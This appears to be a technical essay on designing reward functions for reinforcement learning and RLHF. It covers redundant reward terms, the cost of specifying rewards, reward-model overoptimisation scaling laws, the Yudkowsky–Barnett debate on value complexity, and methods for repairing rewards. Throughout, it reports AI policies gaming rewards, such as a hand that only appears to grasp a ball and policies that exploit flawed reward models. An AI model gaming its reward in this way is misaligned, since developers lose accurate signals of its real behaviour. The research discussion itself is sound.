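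| Epsilon | It improves accuracy very slightly but makes the system more complex | A bonus raises a benchmark score by a fraction of a point |
| Correlated | It moves together with the feature that really matters | A citation bonus earns credit for accuracy because accurate answers happen to cite more |

DeepSeek-V3.2's language reward may be a legacy term, since DeepSeek kept it after finding another way to preserve language consistency.

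Little-used features can cause sudden failures. In one of the paper's examples, a company changes its product numbers but leaves both the old and new numbers in its prediction system. The model still relies on the old numbers for some products, so it fails a year later when someone deletes the code that supplies those numbers.

Something similar could happen with a format reward that checks for a particular pair of tags. If the developers change the tags and forget to update the reward, every answer fails the check. When the format point is added to the total, this does no harm under GRPO, because all the answers lose the same amount. But if the reward gives credit for correctness only when the format is right, every answer scores 0 and the policy stops learning.

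Removing a term can also change the effect of the remaining terms. Sculley and colleagues call the general principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If developers using standard GRPO remove one of four independent terms of equal variance, the contribution of each of the other three rises from 0.5 to 0.58. The developers may then have to adjust the weight of a KL penalty in the training loss, which makes the removal more work.

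### Leaving out one term at a time

Sculley and colleagues recommend regularly leaving out each feature of a system in turn and measuring the result, to find features that are no longer needed. Testing a reward function with n terms this way takes n + 1 training runs, one with all the terms and n with one term left out. DeepSeek-R1's five kinds of reward would take 6 runs, or 30 if each run were done five times to allow for chance.

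The comparison also needs a measure from outside the reward, such as the software tests that Ruan and colleagues used for their coding agents.

Even with a good measure, testing terms one at a time can mislead. Suppose a length penalty and a rubric criterion each prevent padding. If the developers remove either one, the other still keeps answers short, so both look unnecessary, but padding returns if they remove both. The developers can avoid this by removing one term and then testing the rest again. Testing the removal of every pair of terms from a five-term reward would take another 10 runs, and testing every combination would take 32 in all.

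Published tests do not provide a reliable estimate of how many reward terms are unnecessary. Reports on InstructGPT, four models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, and two methods for training agents describe ten components in total. Only four have a clear removal test, and none of those tests showed that a term could simply be removed.

Researchers often run such tests to show that a component they propose is useful, so the components they test tend to be ones that work. They are less likely to test a term they inherited and never thought about, even though such a term is more likely to be unnecessary.

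### Estimating a term's influence without removing it

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), describe a cheaper way to look for weak terms. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms train a network to estimate Q(s, a), the total discounted reward that the policy can expect if it takes action a in state s and then continues as usual. Normally the network gives one number for the whole reward. In value decomposition it gives a separate number for each term, learned from that term alone, and the algorithm adds them up with the reward's own weights:

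Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + wₙQₙ(s, a)

The separate values add up to the usual value because the reward is a weighted sum, and the expected total of a sum equals the sum of the expected totals. A designer can then see how much future reward to expect from each term under the policy.

A term can supply a lot of reward without affecting what the policy does, so the researchers also measure influence. They calculate the direction in which training would change the policy's chosen action, then calculate it again without one term. The size of the difference is that term's influence. All the other terms cancel in the subtraction, which leaves:

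influence of term i ∝ |wᵢ| · ‖∇ₐQᵢ(s, a)‖

Here ∇ₐQᵢ is the rate at which the term's expected total changes as the action changes. For example, suppose a car's action is how far to turn the wheel. Its expected reward for progress changes by 3 points per unit of steering and its expected collision penalty by 1 point, while its survival bonus is 50 points however it steers. Progress then has 75 per cent of the influence, collisions have 25 per cent and survival has none, even though the survival bonus is the largest number.

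MacGlashan and colleagues applied the method to Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft with nine reward terms covering landing, crashing, two kinds of engine use, angle, position, speed and contact by each of the two legs. Averaged over ten training runs, the crash penalty had a lot of influence at first and less later, which suggests that the policy first learned not to crash. The terms for position, angle and speed stayed influential throughout. Several others never had much influence, and the researchers write that these might be unnecessary or might need more attention. A term can have little influence because it is unnecessary or because its weight is too small for its purpose.

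An average can also hide a term that matters only occasionally. In one run by a simulated two-legged robot on an obstacle course, the reward for moving forward had more influence than the penalty for falling except at two points, when the robot was about to fall into a pit and when it had got stuck and could only stand or fall. The penalty might look minor over the whole run, even though it had the most influence when the robot was at risk. A coding agent's penalty for deleting a database would probably follow the same pattern.

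The same robot's designers needed to keep a harmful term, the penalty for falling, because deleting it would have removed the incentive to stay upright. Early in training, the penalty had so much influence that the robot tended to stand still. MacGlashan and colleagues started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1, and the robot made more forward progress during that early period.

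The network is harder to train because it has to predict several quantities instead of one. Across eight simulated tasks, a simple version of the method did clearly worse than the standard algorithm it was based on. After two changes to the training procedure, it matched the standard algorithm and did slightly better on average. The researchers also warn that the separate values describe only the policy already trained, and don't predict what a new policy would do if a designer changed the weights and trained again. A low influence score is therefore a reason to test removing a term, but can't replace the test.

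The method has limited use for language models trained with GRPO, which has no value network to divide. Developers could instead record every term's score for every answer and calculate how much each term contributes to the advantages. This would reveal terms that currently contribute nothing, though a penalty among them may still be preventing the fault it was added to correct.

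## What it costs to specify a reward, written or learned

For each term they keep in a reward function, designers have to identify an outcome that matters, decide how to measure it, set the term's weight, and check that the reward as a whole still produces the behaviour people want. Training a reward model on human judgements can save much of the work on terms and weights, but developers then have to collect the judgements and test the model.

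### Terms, weights and checks

The work of setting weights is the easiest to calculate. If a designer tries five values for each weight and trains one policy for each combination, n terms take 5ⁿ training runs, which is 3,125 for five terms and about 10¹⁴ for twenty. Multiplying a whole reward by a positive number does not change which policy is best, so the designer can fix one weight at 1 and do a fifth as many runs, but twenty terms would still take about 2 × 10¹³ runs.

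In practice, designers search far less. Trying five values for each of twenty weights, one weight at a time, takes only 100 runs. This works if the weights have little effect on one another, but a length weight that was right may become wrong once the designer adds a citation bonus. Even a few weights can be hard to set, as Booth and colleagues' experts found with four numbers.

A designer cannot use a similar formula to calculate the work of finding terms, because counting the outcomes missing from a list requires the complete list. Knox and colleagues noted that no agreed list exists for driving.

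How many outputs a designer has to check depends mainly on how rare the fault is. If they read N randomly chosen outputs and find no example of a fault, they can be 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than about 3/N of all outputs. Ruling out a fault that affects one output in 100 therefore takes about 300 outputs, and one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. These numbers don't depend on how many terms the reward has, but the designer has to repeat the check whenever a term or weight changes. They also have to know what to look for. OpenAI, for example, was not testing for flattery when it approved the sycophantic ChatGPT update.

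### Choosing terms and weights by asking questions

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a way for people with no training in reinforcement learning to find reward terms and set their weights without trial and error. The designer first lists the task's objectives and asks why each one matters. For example, if a driver wants to avoid traffic and road construction only because both cause delays, the designer replaces them with the single objective of saving time. The designer then picks a measurable quantity for each objective, such as trip time in seconds.

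Some of these measures are weak proxies. Shi and Knox suggest using peak acceleration, or how abruptly acceleration changes, to measure collision avoidance, but both would barely change if a car slowly knocked over a pedestrian. If a policy could exploit one measure, they recommend using several that it could satisfy together only by doing roughly what the designer wants, and this also adds terms to the reward.

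The resulting list is usually longer than the designer wants. To shorten it, the designer draws a graph with an arrow from each outcome to every outcome it influences, gives each outcome a difficulty score (for instance, how hard it is to measure), and marks the ones the reward must cover. The reward covers an outcome if it includes that outcome directly, or if the outcome has causes in the graph and the reward covers all of them.

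In an invented example, hard braking wears the brakes and makes passengers uncomfortable, and sharp turns also make them uncomfortable. The reward must cover both wear and discomfort.

| Terms in the reward | Cost if sharp turns cost 3 to measure | Cost if sharp turns cost 5 to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Brake wear (3) and discomfort (4) | 7 | 7 |
| Hard braking (2) and discomfort (4) | 6 | 6 |
| Hard braking (2) and sharp turns | 5 | 7 |

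With four outcomes, a designer can compare the options by hand. For larger graphs, Shi and Knox prove that the problem is equivalent to finding the minimum-weight set of points that blocks every path from a root cause to an outcome the reward must cover. Standard network-flow algorithms solve this efficiently.

The set with the lowest specification cost is not always the best reward. When specifying sharp turns has a cost of 5, the method selects hard braking and discomfort, so the reward counts the discomfort from braking twice. When the cost is 3, the reward penalizes braking and turning without measuring discomfort. A penalty on hard braking also discourages a car from stopping suddenly for a child in the road, a risk that Knox and colleagues saw in shaping.

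The method sets the weights by having a person choose between imaginary outcomes. Someone who would pay 4 dollars to arrive ten minutes sooner values a minute at 40 cents or more, so the method discards any weights that give it a lower value. If a minute is worth between nothing and a dollar, the designer can ask about 50 cents, then about 25 or 75 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the range, and ten answers narrow it to about a tenth of a cent.

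With more terms, the possible weights form a region in several dimensions, and each question cuts it near its centre. The number of questions grows as

O(n log κ), where κ = nR/ε

Here n is the number of terms, R is the size of the starting region and ε is the error the designer will accept. The O means the formula leaves out a constant factor, so the actual number could be several times larger. The table uses R/ε = 1,000 and base-2 logarithms, and it also leaves out the constant.

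| Terms | Training runs with five values per weight | Questions, n log₂ κ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 |
| 10 | About 9.8 million | 133 |
| 20 | About 95 trillion | 286 |

Going from five terms to twenty multiplies the number of questions by less than five, and a question takes far less work than a training run. But the two columns measure different work. The answers show what trade-offs a person wants, while training runs also show whether a particular algorithm can learn a good policy from the weights. If a car trained on the person's weights never leaves its parking space, the weights may be right and the training method at fault. Choosing the weights separately from training guards against the reward overfitting that Booth and colleagues found, but the designer still has to train a policy and check it.

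The calculation depends on strong assumptions. The designer must already have the right terms and know which outcomes cause which. If passenger comfort is missing from the list, questions about time and price will never reveal it, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes still applies. The reward must also be a weighted sum, so someone who cares about citations only when the answer is correct, as Verma cared about his search agent's conduct, would need a separate term for correct answers with good citations.

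The answers must also be consistent, because one wrong answer can permanently rule out the correct weights. If a person answers 5 per cent of questions wrongly, the chance of getting all 61 right is about 4 per cent. With an error rate of 1 per cent, it is about 54 per cent for 61 questions and 6 per cent for 286. People probably make more mistakes towards the end, when the questions concern trade-offs they barely care about. Shi and Knox's framework is theoretical, and they did not test it with users or train policies on the rewards it produces.

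### A backflip from 900 comparisons

People can often recognize good behaviour without being able to list its parts. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this ability to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Because they did not know how to write a reward function for a backflip, they watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the clip in each pair that looked more like what they wanted.

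The system trained a reward model on these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, while the policy learned from the model's scores and produced new clips to compare. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could repeatedly flip and land upright. The researchers also used 800 comparisons to teach another simulated robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a program to keep level with other cars in a racing game.

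The researchers supplied the comparisons for these new behaviours. For most of the standard tasks they hired contractors, who knew nothing about the algorithm and took three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 comparisons, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Atari games needed 5,500, and the results were more mixed. In Q\*bert, the program never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are hard to judge.

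In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 human comparisons took about five hours of work, which would cost 36 dollars at the American minimum wage, compared with about 25 dollars for computing. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons much further would save little, because people's time already cost about as much as computing.

The designers still had to make choices that the comparisons did not determine. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes teaching the same robot to do a double backflip on each jump, with 300 comparisons. A reward model that scored each moment separately failed, because a single moment does not show how many times the robot has turned. The researchers had to realize that the model needed to take earlier moments into account, much as a designer has to realize that a written reward lacks a term.

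The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start of training, the clips came from an untrained policy and did not show the situations the policy reached later, so the reward model learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

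### Small errors and large losses

A reward model can be almost perfectly accurate on its training data and still produce a policy with high regret, meaning that the policy earns much less true reward than the best policy would. The reward model's error is usually averaged over the data, so a serious mistake about a rare kind of output barely changes the average, even though training a policy on that reward model can make the rare output common.

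For example, a reward model might score ordinary answers perfectly on a scale from 0 to 1, but give a score of 2 to a strange kind of answer that is worth 0. If one answer in a million is of this kind, the model's average error is two millionths of a point. A policy that fully maximises the score gives only strange answers, so if the best answers are worth 1, its regret is 1 point.

If the starting model also writes one strange answer in a million, a policy that writes only strange answers has a KL divergence of at least ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8. A KL limit of 5 would rule out that policy but still allow one that writes strange answers about 40 per cent of the time. Collecting more data at random helps only slowly. A set of 300,000 comparisons, with two answers each, has about a 55 per cent chance of containing no strange answers.

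A partial remedy from theory is to make the reward model pessimistic, so that it gives lower scores to outputs that are poorly represented in the data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao showing that a policy trained on a reward model fitted in the ordinary way can fail, while one trained on a pessimistic model succeeds if the data cover the right behaviour well enough. To rely on this remedy, developers have to find out what their data cover.

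Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quickly a policy starts to exploit a reward model's errors. Human judgements would have been too expensive for so many measurements, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimised answers against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

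They tried two kinds of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. For each, a simple formula gives the change in the gold score:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The constant α reflects how fast the gold score improves at first, and β how fast the improvement wears off. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain from reinforcement learning is 1 at d = 1, peaks at about 1.36 near d = 2.7, and falls back to zero near d = 7.4, beyond which the policy is worse than when training began.

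Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. They acknowledge that the formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models lost their gains more slowly. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones did not. A KL penalty made the policy stop improving earlier and did not raise the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

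Leaving out the reward model does not avoid the problem. Direct alignment methods train a policy straight from preference pairs, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits them well when GPT-4's judgements are used as a proxy for true quality. The researchers also tried correcting for length. This changed how quality varied with distance from the starting model, but it did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse. Correcting a known bias can therefore leave the general problem in place, even without an explicit reward formula.

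More labels allow more optimisation, but the returns diminish steeply. Aouad and colleagues derive a rule for the largest gain a policy can achieve:

gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. If log M is smaller than K, loosening the limit brings no further gain, and the policy may start to exploit the reward model. If K is smaller, extra comparisons bring no further gain. Ignoring constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the possible gain by about 40 per cent. Doubling the possible gain would take 600⁴ comparisons, or about 130 billion, instead of 600.

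The researchers tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 99.0 per cent for log M, 80.3 for √M and 57.1 for M. The experiment is good evidence of steeply diminishing returns, but it barely distinguishes between the two logarithmic rules. When they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

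The theory assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about their quality. Shi and Knox's questions are much more efficient because each depends on the previous answers, and because the terms are already known. Developers of a general chat assistant use a reward model because they do not have a complete list of terms.

Gao and colleagues' experiments probably understate the problem in one respect. The gold model's preferences were correct by definition, whereas people sometimes prefer an output that only looks right. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a simulated robotic hand learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. A reward model that predicted those human judgements perfectly would still have rewarded the hand for only appearing to grasp it.

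### Where the cost moves

The table compares a written reward with a learned reward model and with a rubric scored by a judge model.

| Work | Written reward | Reward model | Rubric and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what matters | Choosing terms | Choosing examples and instructing the people who compare them | Writing criteria |
| Settling trade-offs | Setting weights | Collecting comparisons | Weighting criteria, or leaving it to the judge |
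| Scoring outputs in training | Usually a short program | Running a network on each output | Running a language model on each output, sometimes several times |
| Checking | Looking for faults in the policy's behaviour | The same, and testing the reward model on the policy's new outputs | The same, and testing the judge's verdicts |
| Keeping up with the policy | Adding terms or changing weights | Collecting new comparisons and retraining | Revising the criteria or replacing the judge |

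The cost of labelling depends on how long each judgement takes. The helpfulness model for DeepSeek-R1 used 66,000 pairs of answers. At four seconds a pair, as with Christiano and colleagues' clips, one person could compare them in about 73 hours. At two minutes a pair, which is more realistic for long answers, it would take 2,200 hours. DeepSeek had another language model make the judgements, so it used computing power instead of paying people. Expert judgements, such as those by clinical psychologists in the data behind Baldo and colleagues' counselling model, cost even more.

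Scoring with a judge model can also require many calls, about 100,000 in one of Baldo and colleagues' training runs. Audits, such as Mahmoud and colleagues' checks on their training judge, add to this work. These groups published numbers of pairs and calls, but the only prices here are Christiano and colleagues' from 2017, which are a poor guide to current costs.

Renewing the reward model is expensive for a different reason, which is that it never clearly ends. Gao and colleagues calculated what might happen if developers collected new comparisons and trained a new reward model k times during a run, at equal distances. The final gold score would rise by

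β · d · log k

At d = 7.4 in the earlier example, a single reward model gave no gain, while four used in succession would give a gain of about 5.1. Going from four to eight would add about 2.6, as much as going from one to two, but would take four more rounds of labelling instead of one. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that distances add up. They expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

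Renewal may also help less than the formula suggests, since a policy trained on Baldo and colleagues' corrected reward model soon learned to exploit it. The backflip example shows that learning a reward can greatly reduce the work of specifying one behaviour in a simulator. For a general assistant, much of that work continues as long as the developers keep training the policy.

### Whether a short specification can be enough

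Some writers on AI risk doubt that any list of terms could be long enough. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a device, the Outcome Pump, that resets time until the outcome its user specified occurs. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so he tells the device to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.

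He could patch the wish by ruling out explosions, but then she might fall from a window and break her neck. He wants her alive, unhurt and not traumatised, and he would rather the family dog survived too. The device also has a general safeguard, a regret button, and strongly avoids any outcome in which the user presses it. In the story, a burning beam kills him before he can reach the button, so the safeguard fails to register an outcome he had reason to regret.

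Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He thinks the shortest full description of a person's judgements is finite but very long. A patch records one judgement about one route to the goal, so a user who relies on patches has to foresee every route. In a note added in 2024, he wrote that the essay is about how complex human values are, and does not claim that an advanced AI would fail to understand them.

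The Outcome Pump searches every physically possible outcome, which no trained policy does. A short specification can work when the search is narrower. Choosing between two clips gives at most one bit of information, so 900 choices give at most 900 bits, about as much as two lines of text. (The option to call a pair equal adds a little.) That was enough for a backflip because the robot could do little except move its joints, and because the researchers kept watching it. The same amount of information would not be enough to describe everything people want from an assistant that can use the internet.

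Language models may change this, because they have already learned a great deal about human judgements from text. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, makes this case against Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He distinguishes three achievements:

- An AI understands what people value.
- People have a function they can consult that tells good outcomes from bad about as well as a person would.
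- An AI pursues what that function calls good.

Barnett agrees that MIRI always expected advanced AI to understand human values, and that making an AI pursue them is a separate problem. But he argues that MIRI's researchers expected it to be hard to build a function that judges outcomes by human values, and that GPT-4 was already close to providing one, because anyone could describe an outcome to it and usually get a sensible verdict. He thinks the complexity of human values shows that developers should have AI learn them from data instead of writing them out by hand, but that it is little evidence of how hard alignment is.

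In the comments on Barnett's essay, Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict whether people would give something a thumbs-up. He said the hard part is shaping what the AI prefers, and that complexity makes this harder because developers have to instil something large and detailed. Barnett answered that he had never accused MIRI of thinking the prediction would be hard.

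Another commenter suggested that the disagreement was about how much information developers need to supply. If values are complex, they are a small target that training is unlikely to hit by chance. But with a good language model, the specification could be a short instruction to ask the model what is good. Barnett called this a reasonably accurate summary of his position.

One objection was that an instruction to phone a stranger and ask what is good is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Defenders of Barnett's view replied that a stranger would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model built into the system could follow the system's reasoning at every step. This answers the practical objection but leaves open whether the rest of the system would act on the advice, or learn to phrase its questions to get the answer that suits it.

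Others questioned the distinction between knowing human preferences and caring about them. One commenter asked what evidence could show that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and does not share them, given that training had changed its behaviour as intended. Vojta Kovarik accepted that current models do care about people's preferences, but said the hard part was making powerful systems care robustly. He meant that they should have no competing goals, apply what they learned correctly in new situations, and keep doing so under much stronger optimisation. He would have been more optimistic if developers could stop users from talking models out of their safety rules without relying on separate filters.

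The gap between Barnett's second and third achievements is crucial for reward design, because a verdict that is reliable for ordinary outputs may become unreliable once a policy is trained to obtain it. Another commenter, Stephen McAleese, pointed out that a reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, so it should contain the language model's knowledge. Gao and colleagues' reward models also started from GPT-3 models, and the policies still learned to exploit them. Those reward models were small by current standards, and larger ones were harder to exploit, but the curves show that a reward model containing knowledge of what people like is not necessarily a safe training target.

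Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment partly supports each side. As Barnett would expect, their three stronger models could detect a decline in the medical answers that the written criteria missed. But the researchers did not train the policy to score well on those models' overall judgement, so the experiment does not show whether that judgement would have stayed reliable under such training.

A safe specification may also be much smaller than human morality. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that the most important motives are those that make an AI reject options for going rogue, and that these need not closely resemble human motives. The argument is about safety, so it would not help a developer who wants an assistant to know when to mention liver disease.

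If Yudkowsky is right, each patch may be worth having while a system is weak, but a long run without new faults is poor evidence that the patches are complete, because a stronger system can reach outcomes that nobody has judged. If Barnett is right, developers can stop trying to list every fault and let a model's general judgement cover the cases they did not foresee. They would still need to find and patch the places where that judgement fails under training.

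## Ways to correct a reward without adding a term each time

To add a reward term, a designer has to notice a fault, describe it and choose a weight. Several methods remove part of this work, and some keep the reward function from growing. Each requires some other input, such as comparisons between behaviors, a limit on a measured quantity, or a recording of a dog's motion to imitate.

### Learning one correction from comparisons

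*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method that keeps the designer's written reward and adds a single learned correction, g:

r = r_written + g

The correction is a neural network that outputs a number for each step of a run, initially zero. In each round, the system trains a policy on the current reward and compares its runs with those of a reference policy, such as one trained on a few human demonstrations. A judge picks the better run in each pair. The system then fits the network to all the comparisons so far and trains a new policy.

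To fit g, the system minimises a loss with three parts:

L = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻

- L_pref is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, applied to the corrected reward.
- L⁺ covers pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly. It grows with the square of the correction to either run, which discourages needless changes.
- L⁻ covers pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly. It grows with the square of the correction to the preferred run only.

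When the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, g can raise the reward of the preferred run or lower that of the rejected one. L⁻ penalizes increases, so g mostly lowers rewards. The researchers chose this because reward hacking usually exploits something the written reward scores too high. The table adapts an example from their paper, with invented numbers. The reference policy always chooses option C.

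| Option | True value | Written reward | After lowering A | After raising C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a policy trained on the written reward chooses A, the reference policy chooses C, and the best option is B. A judge compares A with C and prefers C. If the system responds by lowering A's reward, the policy moves to B after one comparison. If it raises C's reward instead, the policy copies the reference policy, and further comparisons only compare C with itself and add no information. The choice of pairs also matters, because with 1,000 options, a system that compared random pairs would need about 500 comparisons on average to reach one that included A.

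The method can also stop too early. If D were really worth 9, the policy would still settle on B. The judge would keep preferring B to C, and the written reward already ranks them that way, so g would not change. The researchers prove that, under assumptions that include error-free judgements, the policy is at least as good as the reference policy once it stops changing. By the standard of *Correlated Proxies*, that ends the reward hacking, but the policy may not have found the best option.

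The researchers tested the method on simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment, like those Pan and colleagues used, and on a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. After two rounds, it produced much better policies than learning a reward from scratch on every task except traffic, where the two were about equal. With nine runs per method, it was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round on the pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks. No alternative was significantly better once the comparisons had begun.

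The tomato task shows why a flawed written reward can be a better start than none. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward learned from scratch still rewarded the robot every time it entered a square with a tomato, so the robot stayed at one tomato. The true reward counts only the first visit. The written reward had a different flaw, involving a sprinkler that made the tomatoes look watered, but it already scored the tomatoes themselves correctly.

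Each round took 361 comparisons for the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. A program made them using the true reward, with some random errors, because the researchers thought collecting so many from experts would cost too much. They also chose the size and learning rate of g's network using runs from a policy trained on the true reward, which a designer would not have. They tuned the from-scratch method the same way, so the comparison between the two methods is fair, but both might do worse in practice.

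The designer still has to write a reasonable first reward. When the researchers replaced that reward with a random network in the tomato task, the repair did not reach near-best performance, and they suggest learning from scratch in such cases. The quality of the reference policy mattered much less, and even a random policy worked about as well as better ones.

g adds only one term to the formula, however many faults it corrects. But a designer can't tell which faults g corrects by reading it, and has to collect new comparisons to withdraw one correction. g can also contain errors that a policy learns to exploit later. In the insulin task, performance eventually fell when the researchers trained a policy on the repaired reward for much longer than they had during the repair.

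### Treating the written reward as evidence

Learned repair corrects behaviour that a judge has seen. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, deal with a robot that enters a situation its designer never considered. They treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the setting where the designer wrote it. Their main assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in that setting:

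P(written reward | w) ∝ exp(β · w·φ)

Here w is a possible set of true weights. The list φ counts what the robot encounters when it follows the written reward in the design setting, such as squares of grass. w·φ is how good that behaviour would be if w were right, and β represents the designer's competence. The robot starts with a prior, a probability for each possible w, and updates it with Bayes' rule. The calculation also accounts for the other rewards the designer could have written, so a w that rates all behaviour highly is not favoured for that reason.

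In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt to grass. The design map is 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. In the test map, 5 per cent of the squares are lava. Because the design map has no lava, the lava entry in φ is zero, and every lava weight explains the designer's choice equally well. The written reward is good evidence about dirt and grass, but it doesn't reduce the robot's uncertainty about lava.

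The robot then chooses the route whose lowest possible reward under the plausible weights is highest. In a hypothetical example, it has ten moves and earns 1 point for each move spent at the target and 0.1 for each move on dirt. The direct route takes three moves on dirt and one on lava, leaving six at the target. The detour takes six moves on dirt, leaving four.

| Lava weight | Direct route | Detour |
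|---|---|---|
| 0, if the robot takes the written reward literally | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| −1 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| −2 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

The robot takes the detour if the plausible weights go down to −2, but crosses the lava if they stop at −1. The range that the designer allows therefore acts partly as a lava penalty, though it covers every unfamiliar kind of ground at once. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, also requires a prior over the possible true rewards and a feasible way to update it.

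In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' experiments, robots that planned this way entered lava in a smaller share of runs than robots that took the reward literally. This held even without a purpose-built lava detector, when the robot received 50 raw measurements for each square and the designer's reward came from 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the three known types. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, which misled the robot that took the reward literally. The cautious robot had a harder inference, because it had to find weights on the raw measurements that matched behaviour planned from the classifier's labels and work out how uncertain those weights were.

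The researchers also gave the robot two sensors that always agreed on the design map but differed on lava, which one registered as grass and the other as the target. A robot that took the reward literally could head for the lava. The cautious robot could not tell which sensor the designer had meant it to trust, so it went to the target that both sensors identified.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava, and they expect it will need to ask the designer questions. Planning for the worst case also requires a reference point, because the result can depend on which outcome is assigned zero reward. Of the several reference points they tried, the average behaviour on the design map worked best, but they expect the right choice to vary.

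Inverse reward design depends on the written reward working well in the design setting. In the pandemic simulation, the written reward omitted the political cost of lockdowns, and the policy kept restrictions high even when few people were infected. Inverse reward design would treat those restrictions as evidence of what the designer wanted. Learned repair could correct them, because a judge would compare them with the reference policy's milder restrictions.

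### Setting limits in place of weights

Suppose the chat assistant's company wants answers to average no more than 200 words and has no preference below that. A fixed penalty per word keeps pushing for shorter answers even after the average falls to 150. The company could instead train for correctness subject to a limit on average length. A common way to do this is to keep the penalty but adjust its weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, during training:

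λ ← max(0, λ + η · (average length − 200))

With η at 0.00001, an average of 300 words raises λ by 0.001, and an average of 150 lowers it by 0.0005, though never below zero.

This also helps with idle penalties. If the assistant would stay under 200 words anyway, λ falls to zero and the penalty stops affecting training. If only the penalty keeps answers short, λ settles at about the level needed to do so. If padding returns, λ rises again without Dynalize having to rediscover the fault. But a limit on average length doesn't protect any particular sentence, so the assistant could still drop a warning from one answer and pad another.

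The benefit depends on adjusting the multiplier. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this with a short derivation. If R is the reward, C a cost and d its limit, the objective is:

R − λ(C − d) = R − λC + λd

When λ is fixed, λd is the same for every policy, so training maximises R − λC, an ordinary weighted penalty. The paper's own method uses fixed multipliers, so although it starts from limits, it ends with a weighted sum whose weights somebody has to choose.

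*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) applied limits to the scores of language models trained on several reward models at once. Each reward model is a useful guide only up to some score, and above it, higher scores go with worse human ratings. The method adjusts the multipliers that weight the reward models to keep each score within its useful range, so developers no longer set fixed weights by hand. The paper also found that these ranges depend on how the reward models correlate, so a developer who adds another may have to find all the limits again.

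*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how the researchers found a limit for a version of this method with one reward model. They first trained policies to maximise that model's score without a KL penalty, then plotted the results against a gold model to see where quality began to fall. In the real training run, the policy had to reach the score at that point while staying as close as possible to the starting model. To set the limit, they therefore had to let a policy exploit the reward, and they needed a better measure of quality to compare it with. Moskovitz et al. also offer a way to search for the limits within a single run, which saves training but still needs some outside measure to show where quality falls.

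With some proxies, any amount of optimization lowers the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible outputs. When the proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, optimizing it harder first raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40. A limit near the peak would keep most of the gain. When the proxy instead overrates an output that the model already produces half the time, the true reward falls from the start, so it would be best not to train on that proxy.

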